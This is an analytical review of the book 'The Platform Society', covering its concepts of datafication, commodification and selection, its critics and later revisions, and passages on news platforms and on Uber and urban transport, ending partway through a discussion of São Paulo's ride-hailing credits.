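# News, transport, health and education in "The Platform Society" by José van Dijck, Thomas Poell and Martijn de Waal

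## The book's question and its method for studying a sector

*The Platform Society* (2018), by José van Dijck, Thomas Poell and Martijn de Waal, studies what happens to public values when online platforms, most of them privately owned and American, enter sectors such as news, transport, health and education. The authors are Dutch media scholars. On page 6 they apologize for not being experts in the other disciplines they draw on, including law, political economy and business studies.

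"The Platform Society" is organized around two questions, both stated on page 28. Chapters 1 to 6 address the analytical question of what role platforms play in organizing public values in the United States and western Europe. Chapter 7 addresses the normative question of who should be responsible for those values.

The project began in 2013 with a narrower subject. Media researchers at the University of Amsterdam and the WRR, the Dutch government's scientific council for policy, set out to study how social media shaped social life and what policymakers should make of it. As Uber, Airbnb and the course provider Coursera spread, followed by a wave of health apps in 2015, the project's focus shifted from individual platforms to the mechanisms they had in common. The first result was a Dutch report, *De platformsamenleving* (2016), by van Dijck, Poell and de Waal. It covered transport, journalism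 and massive open online courses (university courses that anyone can join over the internet), but had no chapter on health. The English book added one, extended the education chapter to schools and addressed scholars more than policymakers. Its authors insist that it is not a translation (p. ix). In the Dutch foreword, van Dijck and colleagues describe their work as an exploration, not empirical research into the effects of platforms, and that description still applies to the method.

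### Platforms and their roles

*The Platform Society* defines a platform as a programmable digital architecture that organizes interactions between users, who may be companies or public bodies as well as individuals (p. 4). It runs on data, and algorithms and interfaces automate it. An owner with a business model operates it, and terms of service set the rules for users.

The authors use the term "infrastructural platforms" for those that provide basic services on which others depend, such as search, maps, cloud computing, app stores and login. In the West, five companies own most of them: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta) and Microsoft. A sectoral platform serves one sector. Many sectoral platforms are connectors, which link users to providers without supplying the product themselves. The providers are called complementors. The authors use this word with some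 irony, asking on page 20 who complements whom, since Uber would have nothing to sell without drivers.

Airbnb in Amsterdam shows how the book's concepts fit together. Airbnb is a sectoral platform for hospitality. It is also a connector, because it owns no rooms, and the residents who let their flats are the complementors. Its site uses Google Maps and checks identities through Google and Facebook logins, so it relies on the infrastructure of two of the five big companies. More than 22,000 Amsterdam flats a year appeared on the site. Airbnb did not regard itself as a hotel business and so did not follow the rules for hotels. When the city asked for data on hosts to enforce its rules, the company refused, citing its users' privacy. In December 2016 Airbnb agreed to enforce the city's sixty-day limit on lettings. The agreement did not cover its many competitors, and in October 2017 the city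 introduced a register for all such lettings.

Platformization is the authors' name for this process at the scale of a whole sector, as connectors and complementors reshape each other.

### Three mechanisms

Chapter 2 sets out the concepts the book uses to analyse a sector. The first is datafication, the turning of activities into data that a company can collect, process and pass on. Every search, booking, rating and click leaves a record, and a phone adds the time and place. Some of the data go back to users as star ratings and counts of likes. Some go to other firms through application programming interfaces, which let outside software draw on a platform's data within limits that the owner sets. Van Dijck and colleagues call such data "precooked" (p. 35) rather than raw. A "like" button, for example, prompts the liking that it records, and its designers have decided beforehand what kind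 of reaction will count.

Data are worth money because they show what a person wants at a given moment. Commodification starts from this value and turns objects, activities, emotions and ideas into things that people can trade. The authors identify four currencies (money, attention, data and users) and say the trade happens in multisided markets, where one operator connects several groups and sets the terms between them. The operator often lets one group in free because another group will pay to reach it. Facebook charges its users nothing and sells advertisers access to them. Airbnb took 3 to 5 per cent from the host and 5 to 15 per cent from the guest, according to page 39. The larger one group grows, the more useful the platform is to the others, so these markets tend toward monopoly. The business model also affects which data a company collects.

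In "The Platform Society", selection means that algorithms, interfaces and user behaviour filter content, services and people, a job that editors, teachers or expert reviewers used to do. It takes three forms: personalization, reputation scores and lists of trends, and moderation, which is the removal of content or users. Chapter 2 opens with a case from 2011, when Occupy protesters in New York and Boston noticed that their main hashtags never reached Twitter's list of trending topics in either city. The list ranked terms by how sharply their use was rising, which kept a steadily growing movement off it without the deliberate censorship that some suspected.

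Users click on what they see, and their clicks become new data. On Airbnb, a guest's rating is data. A good rating attracts the next guest, whose booking earns the company a fee and leads to another rating. The mechanisms therefore form a loop, and an analyst could start at any point in it.

### Public value and the choice of sectors

Public value is what an organization contributes to the common good. Companies can create it as well as governments, and which values count is a matter for democratic dispute. "The Platform Society" divides the values at stake into two groups. Privacy, accuracy and safety are consumer concerns, which individuals notice and which already get much attention. Fairness, accessibility, solidarity and democratic control concern society as a whole. In Amsterdam, a guest's fire safety belongs to the first group. The second group includes who pays to clean the streets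 after tourists leave and whether residents can still afford to live in the centre.

The grouping is useful because a company can use one kind of value to argue against the other. Privacy is a real consumer concern, but it was also Airbnb's reason for withholding data that the city needed to enforce rules made for everyone. Van Dijck and colleagues notice this pattern on page 3, where they describe values as strategic arguments in negotiations.

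Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal also make the larger claim that American platforms have a libertarian outlook built into their design, in which individuals fend for themselves and owe little to collective arrangements, and that this is why the platforms clash with European governments. Chapter 1 supports this largely with rhetoric, namely Mark Zuckerberg's 2017 manifesto on global community and a think-tank writer's praise of Uber. These texts are good evidence of how the champions of platforms talk, but weaker evidence of what the software does.

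The four cases run from mainly market sectors (news and urban transport) to mainly public ones (health and education). The authors explain on page 5 that the line between private and public has become very hard to draw, and that the conflict is often about privatization. Covering both kinds of sector lets them trace the same mechanisms where firms already competed for customers and where the state paid and professionals set the standards. Plantin (2018), in *Review essay*, finds the method useful for this comparison. Because each chapter examines the same mechanisms, readers can see how the sectors differ, for instance in how much a health app records about its user compared with an online course.

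### Who should be responsible

The answer in chapter 7 is that companies, civil society and governments share the responsibility, and that governments carry a special part of it.

The Platform Society argues that companies should open their data practices, business models and ranking criteria to public scrutiny, and should put long-term public value before short-term gain. It appeals to their self-interest by pointing out that Facebook lost almost 10 per cent of its market value in March 2018, after a whistle-blower revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had tapped the profiles of 50 million users. But it also concedes, on page 150, that companies clean up their practices slowly, if at all. Consumers can do little to speed this up, because anyone who has to make a living can barely leave the big platforms, and even trained lawyers admit that they cannot understand the terms of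 service.

Civil society is willing to act but lacks the means. Citizens can embarrass advertisers, which works better than complaining to the platform. Cooperatives can build platforms that their members own, but few such projects become working products, because investors look for a business model that scales worldwide. Wikipedia is the main exception. Public institutions such as universities, hospitals and statistics offices could act as independent guardians of public values. However, *The Platform Society* points out that these institutions publish open data that companies may use for free, while companies keep the data they gather from the public proprietary.

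The authors turn to governments partly because they have ruled out the alternatives, and partly because governments have the democratic mandate and legal power to protect citizens. On page 159 they give governments the "ultimate duty" to guard public trust, and they want them to act as regulators, users and developers. As regulators, governments need to stop treating privacy, competition, tax and labour law as separate problems, since the companies work across all of them and avoid being placed in established legal categories (Facebook long denied being a media company, and Uber a transport company). As users, they can refuse to buy software that does not meet public standards. As developers, they can build some of the pieces themselves, such as a national identity check to replace the logins of Facebook and Google. The model is Estonia, which has a single portal for public services. The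 authors also suggest a public register of data flows, something like a land registry, where people could see who holds their data and on what conditions.

### What the reviewers objected to

Finger, in *Digital Governance Book Review*, ranked the book's analysis among the best available but found this last chapter naive. Finger complains that the authors identify a structural problem and then offer an ethical remedy, in which everyone sits down together and agrees on values. Finger also objects that they shift between public interest, collective interest and public values, and never settle whose values should win. Part of this is unfair. In Chapter 7 the authors do call for regulation of algorithms, oversight of data flows and new antitrust law, and they had said on page 22 that public values are political stakes. The rest of the criticism holds. They show at length how far governments already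 depend on the big platforms, but do not explain how a dependent government is to force its terms on them. Bye (2020), in a review also titled *The Platform Society*, adds that public values do not become part of a platform's infrastructure on their own, so institutions and citizens have to keep pressing for them. The authors hold a similar view, which makes their failure to explain how to do this more of a problem.

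Finger also calls the chapters on transport, health and education anecdotal and second-hand, and prefers the one on news, the authors' own field. The Dutch foreword's modesty about empirical research only partly answers this criticism. A few well-chosen companies can show how a mechanism works, but not how common its effects are.

Miconi (2020) criticizes the theory most harshly, in a review titled *José van Dijck, Thomas Poell, and Martijn de Waal, The Platform Society*. Miconi argues that the term "platform" is more descriptive than explanatory. The five owners of infrastructural platforms are the "Big Five" familiar from journalism, but they make money in very different ways. Data are central for some, mostly an aid to market profiling for Amazon, and marginal for Apple, which is basically an industrial company.

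The book only partly justifies grouping Apple with Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal write on page 19 that their labels name roles and relationships, and that one company can hold several. Uber is a connector when it matches drivers with passengers and a complementor when another firm's travel app lists it as one option among many. It would become infrastructural if it offered its maps or ratings to others. By that test, Apple belongs with the other four because app makers depend on its App Store, regardless of how Apple earns its profits. But the definition on page 4 also says that a platform is geared toward collecting and monetizing user data, which fits Google and Facebook much better than Apple. Miconi is right on this point. Helmond and van der Vlist (2024), in *Platform*, still describe defining the term as an ongoing challenge.

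Miconi's other main objection concerns commodification. The word comes with Marxist baggage, and for Marx capital extracts value before anyone arrives at the market, because it owns the means of production. The multisided market is an idea from microeconomics, in which groups meet, come to terms and create value by exchange. Miconi thinks the two incompatible. Van Dijck and colleagues could reply that their market was never a meeting of equals, since the operator controls the interface and the data and, as they put it on page 40, can "set the economic rules of the game". If commodification means only that more of life becomes tradable, and the multisided market describes who controls the trade, the two ideas get along well enough, and chapter 2 mostly uses them that way. The cost is that the book has no theory of exploitation. It can establish that Airbnb dictates terms to its hosts, but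 it offers no way to work out whether Airbnb's cut is too large. (Miconi also finds too little about labour, which matters most for transport.)

### Revisions since 2018

In later work, van Dijck has kept the book's questions but revised much of the framework for studying them. The book defined platformization in terms of two parties, connectors and complementors. Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck (2019), in *Platformisation*, widened the definition to cover the spread of platforms' infrastructures, economic processes and governmental frameworks through different sectors, and how people reorganize their cultural practices and imaginations around platforms.

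*The Platform Society* (2018) compared the ecosystem to a system of stars and planets. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (van Dijck, 2021) compared it instead to a tree, whose layers depend on one another and form a hierarchy. The tree draws attention to three ways in which power concentrates. Roughly, in vertical integration a company comes to own several layers; in infrastructuralization its service becomes one that others cannot do without; and in cross-sectorization it carries its advantage from one sector into the next. The book had already described all three in scattered remarks. Naming them repairs a weakness of its method, because someone who studies one sector at a time can easily miss power that builds up between sectors. *Governing Trust in European Platform Societies* (van Dijck, 2022) kept the earlier definition of a platform and put more weight on trust and on Europe's dependence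 on American and, to a lesser extent, Chinese companies.

The largest extension is *Governing the Digital Society* (2025), a volume on platforms, artificial intelligence and public values that van Dijck edited with Karin van Es, Anne Helmond and Fernando van der Vlist, who had drawn the diagrams for the 2018 book. The *Introduction* by van Dijck, van Es and colleagues (2025) distinguishes governance by technology from governance of technology, and this distinction replaces datafication, commodification and selection as the organizing structure. The Dutch report of 2016 had already borrowed it from the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie. The editors are also blunter about the conflicts between privacy and security and between fairness and efficiency, and they write that nobody can buy public values "off the shelf" and install them.

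One chapter partly supplies the procedure that Finger found lacking. Mathilde Sanders and van Dijck examine decentralized social networks such as Mastodon, which many people treat as the virtuous opposite of Facebook and X. They break decentralization into technical parts (software, protocols, servers) and organizational ones (moderation, ownership, business model), and argue that a mixture of centralized and decentralized elements may serve public values better than either extreme. They give developers and users a guide for deliberating about the trade-offs, but not a rule for settling them.

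Fabian Ferrari argues that democratic oversight of AI systems such as ChatGPT requires that regulators can observe them, the public can inspect them, and someone can modify them. Lisanne Hummel's chapter stays closest to the book's 2018 argument. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on applications in high-risk sectors. Hummel objects that this focus overlooks the early stages of AI development, where the big technology companies set the conditions for all other developers.

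## News: from editors' judgement to platform data

News was one of the first sectors that online platforms changed, and the one van Dijck and colleagues know best. In chapter 3 (pp. 49–72) they look at two public values. One is journalistic independence, which newspapers protected by keeping their editors apart from the staff who sold advertising. The other is accurate and comprehensive coverage, which brings important events and a broad range of opinions to everyone's attention. Van Dijck and colleagues know that newspapers often fell short of both. Publishers chased advertising and reporters leaned on government sources long before Facebook existed. They argue that platforms intensify these old pressures and add new complications (p. 51).

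### How the newspaper came apart

*The Platform Society* follows the technology writer Nicholas Carr, who described the newspaper as a bundle of articles and advertisements. Because printing and delivery were expensive, it made sense to put court reports, football results and used-car ads in the same paper. Readers subscribed to the whole bundle, and advertisers paid to get their attention as they turned the pages.

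From the mid-1990s, Craigslist and eBay took classified ads, an important source of income, away from publishers. Search engines did more damage in the following decade, as Google came to dominate online advertising and sent readers straight to single articles, past the front page. Aggregators such as Google News and Apple News then collected articles from many publishers in one place, so people saw the aggregator's front page instead of the publisher's. Social media did much the same with a wider mix of content, because anyone could post anything there. By 2016, 46 per cent of Americans and of people in the EU were getting news from social media, and Google and Facebook together took 60 per cent of American digital advertising revenue (p. 53).

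Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal call this process unbundling and rebundling. It makes comprehensive coverage harder to fund, because in a bundle the popular articles helped to pay for the dull but necessary ones. Once readers pick out single articles, each has to pay for itself, and a publisher has less reason to offer the full range. The authors raise this as a question on page 52 and give no figures on what newspapers stopped covering.

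### Audience data in the newsroom

When articles circulate separately, publishers need to know where each one goes, and several companies built tools for this. Chartbeat measured readers' attention in real time, and editors could use it to test two versions of a headline and keep the one that did better. NewsWhip checked activity on Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and other platforms every two minutes so that journalists could spot stories as they went viral. CrowdTangle let publishers follow how their own and their competitors' articles were spreading. Facebook bought CrowdTangle in late 2016 and offered it for free, with tutorials.

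HuffPost, BuzzFeed and the New York Times used such data differently. HuffPost, a general news site, used a wide range of metrics to choose subjects and adjust headlines. It also used them for long-term planning, because it wanted a loyal audience rather than a new one every day. BuzzFeed began as an experiment in what people share with each other. It combined its own data and the platforms' data with descriptions of the content of each article or video, and tried to predict when and why something would go viral.

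The New York Times was late to use audience data. An internal report leaked in May 2014 warned that digital rivals were succeeding through better social, search and community tools. That autumn the paper set up an audience development team, which tracked traffic, suggested keywords for search engines and invited editors to join the conversation when a story was trending. Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal describe the typical newspaper as a hybrid, guided partly by editors' judgement and partly by data (p. 58).

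Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal argue that audience figures never measure readers' wishes alone, because people can react only to what Facebook has chosen to show them. An editor who follows the figures is therefore following Facebook's priorities along with the public's, so doing this does not necessarily make a newsroom more democratic. The argument is good, but the evidence for it is thin. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and descriptions of tools, which can show that editors look at the figures but not how many stories they drop or commission as a result.

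### Links, hosted articles and paywalls

Newspapers used to connect readers with advertisers themselves. On Google and Facebook, they became one of several groups that the platform connects. The authors distinguish two ways for publishers to make money there (p. 60). In a networked strategy, a publisher posts links and headlines on platforms to draw readers back to its own site, where it can show them ads or ask them to subscribe. In a native strategy, the platform hosts the article itself, so readers stay on the platform.

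Publishers earned little from links, because so many websites now sold advertising that the price of reaching a thousand readers kept falling. As a solution, Facebook offered to host their articles. It launched its Instant Articles programme in May 2015 and promised that articles would load ten times faster on a phone. Publishers could run advertising they had sold themselves, and Facebook's network would fill the empty slots for 30 per cent of the revenue.

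Facebook also had direct access to the data on who read what, while publishers got only part of it, which was probably a greater loss to them than the 30 per cent. A publisher that hosted everything there would have become a mere complementor, supplying articles to Facebook's audience. A publishers' trade association found that 43 per cent of users did not know which publishers had produced the stories they saw on platforms.

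Publishers differed in how much they relied on platforms. BuzzFeed published as much as 75 per cent of its content on other companies' platforms, Nieman Lab (2016) reported, while its own site held steady at 80 million American visitors a month. The New York Times and the Guardian tried Facebook's Instant Articles, found the revenue disappointing and left. They lost little by leaving early, because Meta closed the programme in April 2023.

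Publishers also revived the advertorial as "native advertising", paid material that looks and spreads like an ordinary article. Most digital publishers still produced it separately from the newsroom, but readers could not see that separation. *The Platform Society* cites a 2016 survey in which most internet users failed to recognize such pieces as advertising.

Subscriptions offered a way to put the bundle back together. The New York Times, the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal let readers open a set number of articles before asking them to pay. A publisher with subscribers knows who its readers are and can sell advertising that reaches them directly. Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal add on page 62 that this works only for papers with a strong enough reputation that people will pay. They do not discuss another drawback, that coverage behind a paywall is comprehensive only for subscribers.

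### The photograph and the News Feed

In 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted a set of famous war photographs on Facebook. The set included *The Terror of War*, in which Kim Phúc, a young Vietnamese girl, runs naked down a road after a napalm attack. Facebook deleted the post and later suspended Egeland. When the newspaper Aftenposten posted a report on the suspension with the same picture, Facebook deleted that post too. Aftenposten's editor, Espen Egil Hansen, complained in an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg that Facebook's rules did not distinguish child pornography from famous war photographs, and thousands of people posted the picture in protest. Facebook then restored the picture, citing its historical importance.

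The authors point out on page 64 that such a picture, taken today, could not become famous on a platform with these rules, because moderators would remove it before anyone knew it mattered. They also blame time pressure. Facebook manuals leaked in 2017 showed that moderators often had ten seconds to make a decision. Facebook meanwhile insisted that it was a technology company, not a media company, which let it do part of an editor's job without accepting an editor's obligations.

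Facebook selects content mostly by ranking posts in the News Feed, the stream a user sees first, rather than by deleting them. In a 2017 experiment in Sri Lanka, Guatemala, Bolivia, Cambodia, Serbia and Slovakia, it moved posts by media organizations from the News Feed to a separate feed. News outlets there lost much of their traffic. Early in 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook as a whole would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from the media.

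It is less clear whether such ranking confines people to "filter bubbles" of opinions they already hold. Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal write that this is still contested after years of research (p. 65). They cite a 2015 study in which Facebook's own researchers found that a substantial part of the hard news in the News Feed crossed ideological lines. Facebook attributed any remaining narrowness to users' choice of friends and their tendency to click less on what they disagree with.

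Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal care less about whether this is true than about what it assumes. A newspaper editor is responsible for the range of the paper's coverage, but in Facebook's view each reader is responsible for the range of their own news, which turns comprehensiveness from a public value into a personal one. The argument holds even if filter bubbles don't exist, because a reader with a varied feed would still have nobody to hold responsible if it stopped being varied.

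*The Platform Society* almost certainly overstates BuzzFeed's output. It reports on page 66 that in 2016 BuzzFeed produced an average of 6,365 posts and 319 videos a day, against about 230 items at the New York Times. It takes this as a sign that digital publishers had become "content factories", which publish first and leave the filtering to users. The book's source is an article by Robinson Meyer in *The Atlantic*. The American Press Institute's digest *Need to Know* (2016) summarized that article and gave daily figures of 222 for BuzzFeed, 230 for the New York Times and 500 for the Washington Post. The book's two numbers for BuzzFeed add up to 6,684, or 223 a day over a thirty-day month, so they seem to be monthly totals. The marketing publication WARC later put BuzzFeed's output at more than 1,200 pieces a week, or about 170 a day, which also fits. So BuzzFeed published about as much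 as the New York Times and less than half as much as the Post, and the contrast in volume between digital and older publishers disappears.

### The false-news dispute of 2016

In 2016 critics accused Facebook first of editing too much and then of editing too little. In May the technology site Gizmodo, citing a former member of the team behind Facebook's list of trending topics, reported that human editors routinely suppressed conservative news. Many people had assumed that software alone compiled the list. Before the presidential election that autumn, critics complained about invented stories presented as journalism. Some came from young Macedonians who copied material from right-wing American sites, added sensational headlines and earned money through advertising networks such as Google's AdSense. The BuzzFeed journalist Craig Silverman found that the top twenty false stories drew more engagement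 (likes, shares and comments) than the top twenty from major news outlets. His comparison covers only the most successful stories, so it does not show how much false news an ordinary user saw.

The authors are less careful about disinformation and partisan media than about filter bubbles. They write that disinformation travels further than hard news, and cite a study of Twitter by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral. But that study compared true and false stories that fact-checkers had examined, and most hard news is never fact-checked in this way. On page 69 they also write that a closed right-wing media system around the website Breitbart could form "precisely because" platforms allow personalization. Their source, research by Benkler and colleagues, traced which sites people shared. Sharing patterns can show that such a cluster exists, but not whether Facebook's software or its users' tastes created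 it, a question the authors left open on page 65.

Later work gives a mixed picture of the scale of misinformation. In *Trends in the diffusion of misinformation on social media*, Allcott and colleagues found that engagement with false-news sites on Facebook fell after the election but still averaged about 60 million a month. But in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) cite growing evidence that most users rarely see misleading content. These results can both be true if a small group of users accounts for much of the engagement.

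### Experiments on feeds

Several research teams have since worked with Meta to test the effects of changing some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds. They restored chronological order, removed reshared posts or showed less from like-minded sources. According to the summary by Stray and colleagues, none of these changes detectably affected polarization or other political attitudes.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved to the right on current issues. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as inflation,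 immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance did not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Something similar may explain the results at Meta, because switching an algorithm off in an experiment cannot undo its earlier effects.

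Gauthier and colleagues recorded what participants saw and found that the algorithm demoted posts by traditional media and promoted conservative content, including posts by political activists. This finding, the most relevant to chapter 3, supports the book's argument that selection by platforms weakens the position of professional journalism, although it comes from a single platform in the year after Elon Musk bought it. The algorithm's gain in engagement may also vary over time. In a simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), the chronological feed, rather than the algorithmic one, raised engagement in about a third of the months.

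Stray and colleagues also tried to build better feeds, using a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 presidential election. They assigned 9,386 users to one of five new rankings or to a control group. One ranking, Add News, inserted articles matched to each user's interests from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings. This is close to what van Dijck, Poell and de Waal call for in chapter 3, and it produced a statistically significant fall in polarization.

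Across all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by only about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so a company could adopt such a feed without losing much of its audience. But the researchers found no effect on people's knowledge of the news. The extension did not work on phones, and one that did might have more effect. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that better selection alone will produce a better-informed public.

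### Open rules and a council

Some critics wanted Facebook to carry the same editorial responsibility as a newspaper. Van Dijck and colleagues reject this on page 70 for two reasons. First, the comparison with a newspaper is inaccurate, because Facebook's software, its users' sharing and publishers' tactics together determine what people see there. Second, full responsibility would bring full control, making the company that deleted *The Terror of War* the editor for billions of people.

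Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal want platforms to disclose their content guidelines, their rules for fact-checking and the principles behind their algorithms. A council of representatives from the news industry, advertising and the public could then set standards for how platforms filter news and how news earns money. The authors offer the council only as an example, and the chapter does not explain who would appoint it or what would happen if a company ignored it. It is also odd that advertisers would help set standards for journalism, when the chapter's first concern is to keep journalism independent of them. The authors may have included advertisers because they have influence over platforms. When large advertisers boycotted YouTube, it had to guarantee that their ads would not appear beside problematic content.

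Meta has since moved further from this kind of oversight. Facebook began working with independent fact-checkers after the 2016 election, but in January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the arrangement in the United States and rely on notes that users write and rate. It had already shut CrowdTangle in August 2024. Newsrooms lost one of the tools that had tied them to platform data, but journalists and researchers also lost a good way to see what was spreading on Facebook. Meta offered a replacement to approved academic and non-profit researchers, but most commercial newsrooms did not qualify. The Platform Society argues on page 72 that democratic governance of news depends on "continuous monitoring", but in this case the company being monitored owned the tool and could withdraw it.

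### Routes to news in 2026

Publishers still depend on Facebook's decisions. According to Press Gazette's summary of the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, Facebook is the biggest social platform for news, ahead of YouTube, which 24 per cent of people use for news each week. The use of Facebook for news is growing again because a change to its algorithm in 2025 made publishers' posts more prominent. Zuckerberg had announced the opposite change in 2018.

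AI chatbots are a newer route to news. According to the same report, the share of people worldwide who use one for news each week rose from 7 per cent in 2025 to 10 per cent in 2026, with no increase in Britain or the United States. Chatbots take unbundling further than *The Platform Society* describes. A search result or a Facebook post leads to an article, even if the reader never sees the rest of the paper. A chatbot can combine facts from several articles into one answer, and a reader satisfied with it has no reason to visit any of the publishers.

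## Urban transport: Uber, public transit and drivers' work

In December 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that Uber provides a transport service. A taxi drivers' association in Barcelona had sued the company in 2014 for unfair competition, because neither Uber nor its drivers, private individuals using their own cars, had the licences that the city's taxi rules required. Uber said it only connected people through an app, and the Spanish judge asked the European court whether that was all it did or whether it provided a transport service.

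EU law shields online intermediaries from many national restrictions, and if Uber had counted as one, the Spanish court could not have treated its lack of licences as unfair competition. Transport falls outside that protection, so each member state sets its own rules for it. In a press release, *The service provided by Uber connecting individuals with non-professional drivers is covered* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that Uber did more than introduce drivers to passengers. Neither group could do without the app, and Uber had "decisive influence" over drivers' working conditions. The ruling concerned rides with non-professional drivers and left open whether any driver was an employee.

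Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal begin chapter 4 (pp. 73–95) with this case because Uber denied belonging to the sector it was changing, as Facebook did with the media. Companies in a sector share its obligations, which in urban transport include safety, affordable fares, vehicles that disabled people can use and service in every part of the city. The chapter groups these obligations under the quality of transport and treats drivers' rights as a second public value.

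### Buses and taxis in one app

Phones and sensors collect data on cars, drivers, passengers and traffic, which software can use to match a passenger with a nearby vehicle, whether a city or a company runs it. Google Maps can show public transport timetables for 18,000 cities, using a data format Google developed, and offers an Uber ride next to them. Transit agencies in Dallas and Atlanta let passengers book an Uber to or from the station in the agency's own app. Meanwhile, Uber and Lyft began to sell shared rides, and Lyft tried a fixed-route shuttle in San Francisco, much like a bus service.

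Van Dijck and colleagues conclude that public and private transport are becoming hard to tell apart (p. 79). In *Coding Out Justice* (2021), Monahan argues that including a city's buses and trains in Uber's app threatens the survival of public transit and its ability to serve people fairly, because passengers then have to go through Uber to reach a public service. The danger is real if the app becomes the only practical way to find a bus. As long as the transit agency keeps its own app and publishes its timetables, a listing on Uber could also bring it passengers.

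Cities want the companies' trip data because it would show which neighbourhoods drivers avoid, where the roads are congested and where a new bus line might be worthwhile. Uber can also detect potholes, using the motion sensors in passengers' phones. But companies regard the data as a competitive advantage, and they also cite their customers' privacy. The Platform Society cites a 2016 study for the research group TransitCenter, which found that in 79 per cent of cases where regulators sought access, Uber wanted to provide less data than they had asked for.

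That figure describes Uber's bargaining position, not what regulators finally received, and some of the requests may have been too broad. Privacy is also a real concern, since a record of someone's trips can reveal where they live and work. Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal propose publishing aggregated data, but Boston's experience shows that this is difficult. Uber agreed to share data with the city but grouped the trips by postal code, which was too coarse for a local transport company to learn anything about its own network.

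### How Uber sets fares

At the time of the book, Uber generally kept 25 to 30 per cent of each fare, and a flat booking fee could push its share toward 40 per cent on short rides. Uber also set the fare, which rises under surge pricing once demand exceeds the supply of drivers by a certain amount. Uber defends this as a way to get more drivers onto the road when bars close or the weather is bad. Fares reached eight times the normal rate during a New York snowstorm, and they also jumped during a hostage crisis in Sydney.

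In 2017 Uber began testing route-based pricing, which quotes a fixed fare in advance. Software estimates what a passenger in a given situation would be willing to pay, so a trip from a rich neighbourhood can cost more than one of the same length and duration from a poor one. *The Platform Society* discusses this scheme together with surge pricing on page 81, and asks whose interests they serve. It mentions an important difference between them only in an endnote. Under route-based pricing, drivers still received a set rate for distance and time, so a higher fare did not increase their pay. Uber's main defence of surge pricing, that higher fares attract more drivers, therefore does not apply to route-based pricing.

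Later research supports this suspicion. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns and colleagues, 2025), a study done with British drivers, analyses 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers before and after Uber introduced a newer form of dynamic pricing. Afterwards, drivers' pay fell, Uber's share rose and drivers spent more time waiting for jobs. The drivers volunteered their data, so they may not be typical, but the study follows the same people over time, which makes the change hard to dismiss.

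Uber also kept its fares low by avoiding costs that taxi firms had to pay. New York taxis paid 30 cents a ride into a fund for wheelchair-accessible cabs, and Uber did not. Stehlin, Hodson and Mcmeekin (2020) similarly argue in *Platform mobilities and the production of urban space* that the 200 transport platforms in their database could launch quickly because they relied on existing roads, pavements and transit systems, often provided at public expense.

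### Traffic and transit after Uber

The most serious prediction in "The Platform Society" is that Uber may put public transport, rather than taxis, out of business (p. 83). The book cites a referendum in Detroit, where voters rejected a $4.6 billion transit plan after opponents called buses and trains "dinosaur mass transit". That argument may not have decided the vote, however. On congestion, the book relies on a newspaper report that traffic in central Manhattan had slowed by about 12 per cent since 2010, but much else changed in that period too.

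Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal were right about congestion. Erhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, compared San Francisco's traffic in 2016 with a simulation without Uber and Lyft. Weekday delays had grown by 62 per cent since 2010, compared with 22 per cent in the simulation.

The effect on transit is less certain. Hall, Palsson and Price (2018), in *Is Uber a substitute or complement for public transit?*, found that Uber raised ridership at the average American transit agency by 5 per cent after two years. Diao, Kong and Zhao (2021), in *Impacts of transportation network companies on urban mobility*, found that ride-hailing cut ridership by 8.9 per cent. Both teams relied on the companies' arrival in different American cities at different times, but reached opposite conclusions. Uber can take people to a station or replace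 their transit trip, and which effect is larger probably depends on the city.

The authors also pointed out that investors were subsidising every ride, and that this could not last. Stehlin and colleagues doubted that the business was viable in the long run. Uber survived, and in 2023 it reported its first annual operating profit as a listed company. By then, a city that had given up its buses in favour of cheap rides would have been dealing with a company that no longer needed to sell those rides at a loss.

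Innisfil, a Canadian town near Toronto, found another drawback when it subsidized Uber rides instead of running buses. Every extra Uber ride needs another subsidy, while an extra passenger on a half-empty bus costs a town almost nothing. In 2019, Innisfil had to cap the number of subsidized trips each resident could take.

### Cooperatives

Some drivers and programmers tried to build platforms without an outside owner. La'Zooz, a ride-sharing app that began in Israel, was governed by its developers. Passengers would pay in a digital currency that they could earn by giving lifts or helping to build the system. Ride-sharing would start in an area only once enough drivers there had signed up, but no area reached that number. An attempt to raise money from the public also failed.

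Denver's Green Taxi Cooperative was more successful than La'Zooz. About eight hundred drivers founded it with the help of a union, the Communications Workers of America. The drivers own the company, govern it democratically and offer their own app. Unlike La'Zooz, it was a taxi firm with members and cars, so it did not have to recruit both drivers and passengers from nothing.

Such cooperatives usually have difficulty attracting investors. American competition law also limits their growth, because it prevents independent cooperatives from agreeing on common prices or standards (p. 87). Stehlin and colleagues see cooperatives and city-run services as promising but still few, and warn that a collapse of the venture-capital boom in transport could cause these experiments to fail too.

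### São Paulo's credits and Helsinki's vans

City governments, unlike cooperatives, control the streets. "The Platform Society" describes a proposal in São Paulo that would make ride-hailing companies buy credits from the city for every mile they carried a passenger (p. 88). The city could charge less for credits in areas with poor public transport, or for rides by disabled passengers. It would reserve 15 per cent of the credits for women drivers.

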